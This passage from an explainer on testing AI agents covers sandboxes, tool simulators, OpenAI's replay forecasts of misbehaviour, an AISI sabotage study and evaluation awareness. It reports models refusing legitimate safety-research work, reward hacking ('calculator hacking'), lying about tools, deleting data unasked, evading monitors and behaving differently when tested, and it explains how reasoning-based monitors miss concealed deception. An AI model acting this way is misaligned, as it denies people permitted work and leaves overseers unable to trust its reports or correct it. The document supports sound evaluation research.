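So it makes sense to combine several checks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* outlines a refund test in which code confirms that the refund went through, that the agent verified the customer's identity and paid no more than $100, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. A second model grades the agent's empathy and the clarity of its explanation. Even a careful check can rest on a wrong definition of success. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's writers expected.

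If the agent can read files or run code, the scoring data must also be out of its reach. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, saves the model's work and shuts down its container before starting the environment that holds the full test data.

A single run isn't enough, because the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If the agent succeeds in c out of n trials, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With six successes in eight trials, pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%. The final score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

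In 2024 GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on the same task (pass^8) was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, that chance would have been 2%. The failures must therefore have been concentrated in particular tasks, which helps developers because they can examine those tasks.

### Four ways to supply the outside world

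What responds to the agent's tool calls affects a sandbox more than any other design choice. There are four main options, and the last has a safer and a riskier version.

| What answers the tool call | Realism | Repeatability | Cost | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed canned replies | Low, since the reply ignores what the agent did | Complete, apart from the model's own variation | Very low | Almost none |
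| A tool simulator | Plausible, but possibly untrue | Low, unless testers save the replies | Little to build, but a fee for every run | Low, unless the simulator has real access |
| A working copy with synthetic data | High for rules and records that the builders included | High after each reset | High to build and keep up to date | Low, unless live credentials get in |
| Live services, read-only | High for looking things up, low for changing them | Low, because the records keep changing | Low to connect, plus work on privacy | Exposure of private data, extra load on the service |
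| Live services, full access | Highest | Lowest | Real money and close supervision | Every mistake has real effects |

With canned replies, the shop's lookup function always returns the same kettle order, and its refund function always reports success. This is enough to test whether the assistant applies the thirty-day rule. But if the assistant swaps two digits of the order number, the lookup still returns the right order, so the test misses the mistake. In live use, the lookup might return a stranger's order, and the assistant might refund it.

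In a tool simulator, a second language model is given a description of each function and writes the replies, so it can respond to any order number. The shop can even test functions that its engineers haven't built yet. ToolEmu, an early simulator, used GPT-4. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) points out that ToolEmu's "sandbox" only imitates tools and provides no isolation, so an agent that can also run real code still needs a container. For the refund assistant, a simulator would probably hide the problem of stale records. When a customer writes that the kettle came yesterday, the simulator is likely to invent a record that agrees. The shop's real delivery records might update only once a night and still list the kettle as out for delivery, in which case the real assistant would refuse the refund.

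A working copy runs the shop's own order software on invented orders, much as τ-bench does. A refund changes the record, and the assistant sees the change when it looks again. But a copy on a quiet test server rarely times out. On a busy day, the live payment system might complete a refund but fail to send the confirmation, and the assistant would tell the customer that the refund had failed. Engineers can add artificial time-outs, but they have to guess how often real ones happen and at what point.

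The shop can give the assistant read-only access to the live database, so that it works with real records, including stale and contradictory ones. A fake function accepts the refunds, so the shop won't find out what happens when a bank rejects one because the customer's card has expired. The shop also has to protect its customers' details, and it can't easily repeat a test, since an order in transit on Tuesday may have arrived by Thursday.

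Giving an unreleased model full access to live systems removes most of these problems, but Williams and colleagues object that the test itself can then cause the leaks and damage it is supposed to predict. The shop could limit the risk by having employees buy kettles with its own money and return them, but this would miss a fault that appears only when 200 customers ask for refunds at once.

### How convincing can a tool simulator be?

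The four ways can be combined, as Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did in the most ambitious published test of a tool simulator. They wanted to forecast how a new model would behave as a coding agent inside the company. They took about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4, and had the newer GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each session, starting from the employee's final message. A session could involve hundreds of tool calls that depended on the state of files and services at the time, and GPT-5.4 had to simulate the results.

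The researchers gave the simulator four aids:

- **The original session.** If the new model made the same call as the old one, the simulator could return the same result, including a passing network failure. This matters because models often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly.
- **The code as it was at the time**, in a container. The simulator could run a command there and report what actually happened, provided the command didn't need the network or other outside systems.
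- **A searchable collection of tool calls and replies** from other sessions, which showed what a given tool's output usually looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services**, so that the simulator could look up what a request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the start of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid seemed to help separately. The researchers had made the test harder by improving the judge's instructions as well as the simulator's, alternating between the two over eight rounds. Differences between the models' habits could also have given the simulation away, since GPT-5.5 produced the simulated endings and GPT-5.4 the real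 ones.

Still, a convincing reply can be false. If the simulator invents a passing result for a program that would have crashed, the judge may accept it, and the agent will continue as though its code worked. A better check is to simulate a model already in use and compare the results with its real behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates that were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. That is reassuring about the average session, but the original session is a less helpful guide when a new model takes a very different path from the old one, which is when a developer most needs an accurate forecast. The study also used only sessions for which the complete state of the code was available, and most organisations that test AI agents have no such archive.

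### The AISI case study

OpenAI started from real work and simulated the replies. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) invented the work as well. They wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research, and they couldn't wait for that to happen in practice. They tested four 2025 models: GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

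AISI's researchers built the sandbox on Petri, an open-source testing tool in which one language model runs the test for another. Sonnet 4.5 played the human researcher and made up the result of every tool call. It could also rewind the conversation and try a different approach, for instance if the tested model refused the job or remarked that it might be in a test. When Sonnet 4.5 was also the model under test, it was in effect talking to a copy of itself. On its own, the model running the test sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. The researchers therefore intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to its model. They copied Claude Code's tools and the way it manages a long conversation, and wrote a detailed system prompt for an imaginary version of it used inside Anthropic.

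Each scenario specified a research goal, a type of work, whether the research concerned the tested model itself, and whether a human took part. For example, the model might have to produce training data that would make its own successor less inclined to preserve itself.

The real sessions came from AISI staff using Claude Code at work. The researchers had a model summarise these sessions as tasks, ran the tasks in the sandbox, and asked models to tell the results from the original sessions. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the sandbox environment was convincing, at least to those models. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise, mostly because they involved more sensitive work than the staff's ordinary coding, and this weakens any conclusion drawn from them.

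Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automatic grader flagged a few conversations, but the researchers read a sample and judged them all false alarms. In most of them the model had done the work imperfectly and given a sensible reason. The researchers warn that a model might commit sabotage only when confident of not being caught, or in a situation they hadn't tried.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help. They objected, for instance, to research that would reduce a model's autonomy, or to taking part in their own training. These refusals matter for the main result, because a model that turns down a task has no opportunity to sabotage it. The simulator caused some of them. It was instructed to look for misbehaviour, and it sometimes made harmless tasks sound worse. For example, it turned a project on improving a model's maths into one on doing students' homework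 for them, which models sometimes refused. But the refusals weren't purely a product of the sandbox, since Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help AISI's staff with their real work, once when the task was simply to format text describing these scenarios.

### Which results to trust

A sandbox gives stronger evidence that a system can do a task than that it can't. If the log and the database both show that the assistant refunded the right kettle, it can do that task. If the assistant fails, the task itself may be broken. Anthropic says this is usually the case when a leading model fails every one of many attempts.

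Sandboxes are also good at catching regressions, tasks that an older version did correctly and a newer one gets wrong. The simplifications do less harm here because both versions face the same ones. The shop has to keep the simulated customer, the data and the memory limits the same, and run each task several times. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, and keeping those the agent has mastered as a separate set on which it should score nearly 100%. Any drop in that score may mean the new version has introduced a regression.

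Long interactions are harder to simulate because every extra turn gives a simulated customer or tool another chance to contradict its earlier output, and a small early error can change everything that follows. Williams and colleagues regenerated only one turn of each conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns hadn't meaningfully improved their estimates, but a single turn may still miss problems that build up over weeks.

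Sandboxes also measure effects on people poorly. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) concludes that simulated shoppers give useful early feedback on whether a shopping assistant works, but fall short on satisfaction and preference. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gave the agent in their study higher ratings than people did for human-likeness and willingness to use it again. A check of the database counts a refund as a success even if the customer had to send fifteen infuriating messages to get it and may never buy from the shop again.

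Finally, a sandbox has the same weakness as a benchmark, in that its percentages describe only the chosen tasks. Suppose the assistant fails 5% of a 120-task test because it mishandles all six gift-card refunds. If gift cards pay for one order in a thousand, hardly any customers will be affected, but if the shop sells mostly to people spending their Christmas gift cards, the assistant will mishandle many refunds in January. The shop can learn how common these refunds are only from real conversations.

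## Can replaying real conversations predict behaviour after release?

By the time the shop wants to replace its assistant, it has thousands of real refund conversations on file. It can give the customers' messages to the new version and see how it would have answered. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation, and they tested whether OpenAI could use it to forecast how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave. Many of the forecasts were close, and they usually got the direction of large changes right. Overall, though, they were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

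### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has seven steps:

1. Pick recent user messages from the live service at random, without favouring difficult ones.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it. The part that remains is called the prefix.
3. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in a copy of the live service.
4. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI uses an automated auditor for this.
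5. Write grading instructions for every kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and freeze them.
6. Count the share of replies that the graders flag for each kind. These shares are the forecasts.
7. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

Suppose a customer wrote that her kettle had arrived cracked, the old assistant asked for a photograph, and she replied that her camera was broken. The shop cuts the conversation there and has the new assistant write the next reply. The old assistant had passed her to an employee, but the new one says it has sent the refund, though it never called the payment function. If the auditor notices several replies like this, the shop writes a grader for false claims of a refund and runs it over the whole sample. If the grader flags 30 replies in 10,000, the shop can expect about three in every thousand after release. The shop must then keep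 the grader's instructions fixed, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether a change in the rate came from the assistant or the grader.

Replaying real conversations appeals to OpenAI mainly because a developer can widen the test by using more computing power instead of having people write more test questions. Real messages also give a model fewer clues that it is being tested.

Williams and colleagues write r(X→Y) for the share of replies that show a given behaviour when model X answers messages taken from model Y's conversations, and r(X) for the share once X is in real use. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, they had it answer messages that people had sent to GPT-5.2, and used r(5.4→5.2) as their estimate of r(5.4).

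The researchers measure the error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasts of half or double the real rate both score 2. For harassment, the forecast was 36.5 flagged replies per 100,000 and the real rate was 63.4, an error of about 1.7 times. To avoid dividing by zero when the graders flag nothing, the researchers calculate the rate for K flagged replies out of N as (K + ½)/(N + 1) instead of K/N.

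### More often or less often?

The study's 1.3 million conversations came from four models, ranging from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. All four were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of content that OpenAI restricts, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing a tool's output. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, so only the GPT-5.4 forecasts tested whether the method could predict behaviour before release.

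The comparison was with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave and that the company already relied on for launch decisions. The set is a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves after release, since GPT-5.1 gave hateful replies to 15.9% of the relevant prompts but in only 0.038% of turns in real use. It might still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last.

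The simulation and the difficult prompts can be compared on nine kinds of restricted content over three launches, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 behaviours, including those for which OpenAI had no difficult prompts, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time.

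Much of the gap between 92% and 54% comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the difficult prompts' six mistakes. No model gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so they indicated no change at every launch. These mistakes should count against the prompts, but all three have the same cause. Without extremism, the simulation would be right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The simulation's one mistake was to predict that GPT-5.2 would produce less sexual content than GPT-5.1. The difficult prompts also predicted a fall, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

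### Against the assumption that nothing changes

A developer also wants to know how common a failure will be. OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because behaviours that are rare in one model tend to be rare in the next, which also raises the correlation for a forecast of no change.

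So the researchers compared the simulation with that forecast, which took each behaviour's real rate under GPT-5.2 as the prediction for GPT-5.4. The table shows some of the best and worst results, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
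| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The method's best result was its forecast for lying about tools. The rate more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new level almost exactly. The old model's record alone would have given OpenAI no warning of the increase.

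The formal test scored each forecast by how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were correct. With K flagged replies out of N and a forecast rate p, the score is −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N, and lower is better. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse.

To see what chance could produce, the researchers took the difference between the two methods for each behaviour, flipped the signs in every possible combination (about a million for 20 behaviours), and counted how often the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the actual average did. This happened in 66% of combinations (p = 0.66), so the study offers no evidence that the simulation predicted better overall. The score gives most weight to common behaviours, and the poor forecast for fabricated facts worsened it about as much as the excellent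 forecast for lying about tools improved it.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did much better on behaviours whose rates really changed, beating the no-change forecast on eight of the 11 that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and on three of the nine that changed less. This defence is weaker than it seems, because the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor on the first group, which makes it easy to beat. A developer also doesn't know before release which group a behaviour will fall into. Unlike the old rates, the simulation can provide a warning that a particular behaviour may be about to change, though some of those warnings will be false.

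The simulation estimated the rate better than the difficult prompts did for six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047). The prompts don't give a rate directly, so the researchers had to fit a line for each behaviour through the results of just three earlier models, which is a weak basis for a forecast. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts on non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the real figure was 11.4.

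### When did OpenAI make the forecasts?

The researchers publicly registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The forecasts in the study were therefore made without knowledge of the outcomes, but with a pipeline that OpenAI finished only after users had the model.

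The forecasts made before release did not significantly beat either the no-change forecast (p = 0.64) or the forecast from difficult prompts (p = 0.13). With the April update, the second p-value fell to 0.006. The researchers then found two mistakes in their analysis. One had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. The other, a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, had made the no-change forecast look worse too. Correcting both mistakes gave final p-values of 0.66 and 0.047. Because the team made these corrections after seeing the results, Williams and colleagues say that nobody should treat even the advantage over the difficult prompts as confirmed.

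The researchers deserve credit for publishing every stage. OpenAI's announcement presents the method more favourably. It compares the simulation with competing methods only on behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and it omits the overall test that the simulation failed.

### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic, but behaves as though it had searched for something. Someone who asks for 17.5% of £240 gets the right answer, £42, but may believe that the model checked it against a website. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score in training without doing what the trainers wanted.

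The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Under GPT-5.2 the real rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a fall of about 85%, but the rate roughly tripled. The habit does little harm, but a developer could make the same mistake about a harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current version of their method.

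Calculator hacking is also the study's best evidence that replaying conversations can reveal new failures. The researchers had GPT-5.1 answer messages from GPT-5's conversations, ran the automated auditor over the replies, and found that the auditor would have caught the behaviour before release. No benchmark for it existed because nobody had thought of it. But the team already knew about the problem when they ran this audit, and calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study, so the auditor may still miss rarer faults.

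The auditor found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about three replies per 100,000, assuming the auditor notices any misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. Calculator hacking is the only case that supports this assumption.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated service differs from the real one, or because people send the new model different messages. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate these causes by having it answer messages from its own conversations:

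- **Environment.** They compared r(5.4→5.4) with r(5.4). The model and the messages are the same, so any gap comes from the simulated environment.
- **Messages.** They compared r(5.4→5.2) with r(5.4→5.4). The model and the environment are the same, so any gap comes from the change in conversations.
- **Both together.** They compared r(5.4→5.2) with r(5.4), which gives the error of the actual forecast.

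The two kinds of error can offset each other. Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000. An unfaithful environment halves it to 20, and the use of older messages raises it to 30. The forecast is then too low by a factor of 1.3, which is smaller than the error from the environment (a factor of 2) or from the messages (a factor of 1.5). A good forecast therefore doesn't prove that the simulation was faithful.

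For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service, and they have since corrected this. OpenAI considers it good news that the environment caused these errors, because engineers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will type.

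Matching the software doesn't solve the problem that tools' results change over time. If a shop replays a refund request from three weeks ago and lets the new assistant look up the order, the record will show that the customer has already been refunded, so the assistant will refuse her request. OpenAI's tool simulator for coding agents is an attempt to deal with this problem.

Changed messages may also cause a larger error elsewhere than the small one found here. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive models in the same product, and people presumably used them in much the same way. If the shop's new assistant can cancel orders as well as refund them, customers will start asking for cancellations, and the old conversations will contain hardly any such requests. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method works when a model's abilities change suddenly.

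The rates drift even without a new model. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although the most changeable behaviours varied more between models. The system prompt also changed during those months, which makes this hard to interpret. The researchers had sampled from a long period to get a broad mix of conversations, and now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

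The simulation underestimated emotional reliance by a factor of three, perhaps partly because it replayed only a single reply. If GPT-5.4 gradually makes people dependent on it, the effect might not appear in conversations that began with GPT-5.2. This can't be the whole explanation, since changed messages accounted for an error of at most about 2.5 times. Emotional reliance is a worrying behaviour to underestimate after the events of 2025.

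### Whose conversations?

The forecasts cover only the kinds of ChatGPT conversation that the researchers replayed, which left out business accounts, temporary chats and attachments. They also exclude Codex and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. The refund assistant would use the API, so even if OpenAI could forecast perfectly how GPT-5.4 behaves in ChatGPT, the shop would still know little about how the model will behave with the shop's system prompt and payment function. To find out, the shop would have to replay its own conversations.

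People might well choose temporary chats for subjects they would rather not leave on record, and some of the restricted content is probably more common there. The study can't show whether it is.

Replaying conversations also can't predict most rare disasters. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and still relies on red teaming for those.

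### A version for outsiders

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's conversations because OpenAI keeps them private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to publication. Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the main study, had recent OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with OpenAI's private figures.

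Predictions from the public WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44 for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent conversations. (These are means, which large errors pull up, so they are higher than the median of 1.5.) There were good reasons to expect WildChat to do worse. Its conversations were two or three years old, about two thirds contained no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. People who know that their chats will be published may also avoid sensitive subjects. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use it to tell common failures from rare ones, but it isn't reliable enough for choosing between two similar models.

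Replaying old conversations works worst for predicting how agents behave. Six of the behaviours, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished unfinished work, arise mostly when a model uses tools or works through long tasks, and old chats contain little of either. Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 times they give for all the misalignment behaviours together, and a few rates close to zero may have inflated it. Still, one would expect the errors for these six to be larger.

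Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat messages, and used GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, the automated testing tool that AISI used for its sabotage scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This is surprising, because Petri uses elaborate situations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, while WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Perhaps everyday faults reveal how a model will act when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest another possibility, that Petri's overall scores also mainly reflect everyday faults. They recognise too that GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models. They got nearly the same order when they repeated the grading with o3, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may share that bias.

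Nobody outside OpenAI can check forecasts against ChatGPT's private traffic, so an independent test of the main result would have to come from another company using its own conversations. Some companies already do related work. Anthropic replayed a week of its staff's coding requests when it first tested Mythos Preview, but to look for dangerous behaviour rather than to forecast rates. Nubank simulates customers instead of replaying real conversations, and can run 100 conversations in under ten minutes. Alcobaça and colleagues value this as a way to choose between versions before a live trial. A small company may find that more useful than a forecast, because it needs far fewer conversations to identify a clearly worse version than to forecast rates.

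### Later forecasts

OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, having the new model answer messages from GPT-5.4's conversations. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the improvements and regressions roughly cancelled out. The new model was more likely to pretend to be human and to sound overconfident, but much less likely to invent tool results or present partial answers as complete.

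Nobody could later tell whether those forecasts were right. In its July safety report, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had changed the simulation so much since April that it couldn't fairly compare the old forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. It promised to prioritise such checks in future.

By then OpenAI had also started comparing one model's simulation with another's, so that faults in the environment would affect both. The earlier harassment figures show why this helps. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the simulated rate went from 37.6 to 36.5 per 100,000, while the real rate went from 56.0 to 63.4. The simulated rates were much too low for both models, but they were nearly right in showing little change. Results from direct checks of the environment had improved too. When GPT-5.5 answered messages from its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for restricted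 content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, would produce about the same amount of restricted content overall. It predicted that sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that poor responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Either change could be noise, because OpenAI's statistical test would flag about one in ten unchanged behaviours by chance, and OpenAI did not correct for testing many behaviours at once.

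A forecast for the company's own coding agents is better supported. The simulation indicated that Sol would more often take actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and monitoring of its use inside OpenAI then found an increase of similar size. However, some of the replayed sessions came from an unfinished version of Sol, so the forecast wasn't based purely on an older model's conversations.

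OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same kind of comparison. Sol and the newer Astra each redid the last turn of 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's attempts as seriously misaligned and 34 of Astra's, a 53% drop that is too large to attribute to chance. Minor flags fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

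These results depend on the models' written reasoning. For example, to decide whether a model has fabricated a fact, the grader looks for signs in the reasoning that the model knew the statement was false. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's, and that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to try. The grader would also flag a model less often if it behaved just as badly but wrote less about it.

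Hiding the model's reasoning from the graders probably matters less for the serious flags, because an action such as deleting a database appears in the record of commands whatever the model wrote beforehand. It matters more for the minor flags, many of which concern deception or concealed doubt. The WildChat test gives a rough idea of the effect. When the graders couldn't see the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, a difference that could be chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the evidence is mostly in the reasoning. Running the same graders after release won't reveal this weakness, because they will miss the same lies in the real conversations and the forecast will look accurate.

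## Do models behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested?

Some models do, in some tests. The best-supported finding is that a model that recognises a test may refuse harmful requests it would otherwise comply with, which makes it look safer than it is. But the effect varies widely between models and kinds of behaviour, and may sometimes be the opposite.

People use the term "evaluation awareness" for several things. Suppose the shop tests its refund assistant with a customer called Test Customer and order number 12345. If someone asks the assistant afterwards whether the conversation was a test, it may say yes. It may also write in its reasoning, unprompted, that the order looks fake, and it may apply the thirty-day rule more carefully than usual. Only this change in behaviour directly biases the result. If the assistant notices the fake order but handles the refund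 as it would for a real customer, the shop still learns what it wanted to know. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) also distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it.

### How often can models tell?

Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the best-known early measurement in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and tested how well models could tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83. The score is the chance of rating a random example from a test as more test-like than a random example from real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

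Williams and colleagues later measured GPT-5.2's awareness of testing in real ChatGPT conversations, in replays of such conversations, and in a mixture of ordinary tests. These tests included a maths competition, coding benchmarks and alignment tests, which look for deception and rule-breaking. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classified it as real or a test. Other copies searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how the model is being graded or overseen.

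| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test, when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 1.2–26.8% of alignment tests; none found in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.84–76.0%, highest in alignment tests |

GPT-5.2 could nearly always identify a test when asked, but it usually didn't mention being tested unless asked. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork, so some of its mistakes were reasonable.

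OpenAI presents the close match between real and replayed traffic as an advantage of replaying conversations. Replaying does have this advantage over handwritten tests, but the match isn't surprising, because GPT-5.2 was answering messages that real users had sent to GPT-5.2. The match was less close for agents. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so OpenAI relies more on its real-or-simulated test, in which the judge judged the replayed session to be real 42.6% of the time, against an ideal of 50%.

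Models now often say during alignment tests that they think they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such statements in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 27.7%. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 made such statements significantly more often than earlier models. But newer models don't always make them more often. In AISI's sabotage scenarios, Souly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, while the later Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. They counted even passing mentions, and the models often went on to reason as though the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI couldn't read its reasoning.

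No method measures awareness directly. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat how often a model says it is being tested as a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing so. They treat how often it recognises a test when asked as something close to an upper bound. The gap between the two can be very large, as it was for GPT-5.2. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) objects to measurements that rely on asking, because a model that recognises a test when asked may not have noticed it while working.

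### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Models that say they are being tested tend to refuse more and get better safety scores. This doesn't prove that awareness of the test causes the refusals, because a request for help with a poisoning, for example, might lead a model both to suspect a test and to refuse. To find out whether awareness has its own effect, researchers have to vary it while keeping the task the same.

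One way to test whether awareness of a test changes behavior is to edit the model's reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing reasoning about the test made the model act covertly more often, and adding such reasoning made it do so less often. This is direct evidence that awareness can change a safety result. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who added and removed statements of awareness in models with published weights and found at most small effects on their answers. Perhaps some models write that they are in a test without changing how they respond.

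Another way is to change the numbers inside the model as it works, a technique known as steering. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a typical method. Researchers record these numbers while the model reads real conversations and while it reads test questions, and use the difference to find a direction that represents awareness of a test. They then add or subtract a multiple of that direction while the model works. Because steering doesn't depend on what the model writes, it may also affect awareness that never appears in the model's reasoning.

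Anthropic has steered several Claude models in this way. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced its stated awareness of being tested and sometimes increased misaligned behaviour. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case*, a critical commentary, reports that misaligned behaviour also increased in Claude Opus 4.6, with the largest increases in cooperation with human misuse and in following harmful system prompts. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary, describes the same two increases in Claude Mythos Preview, but only limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

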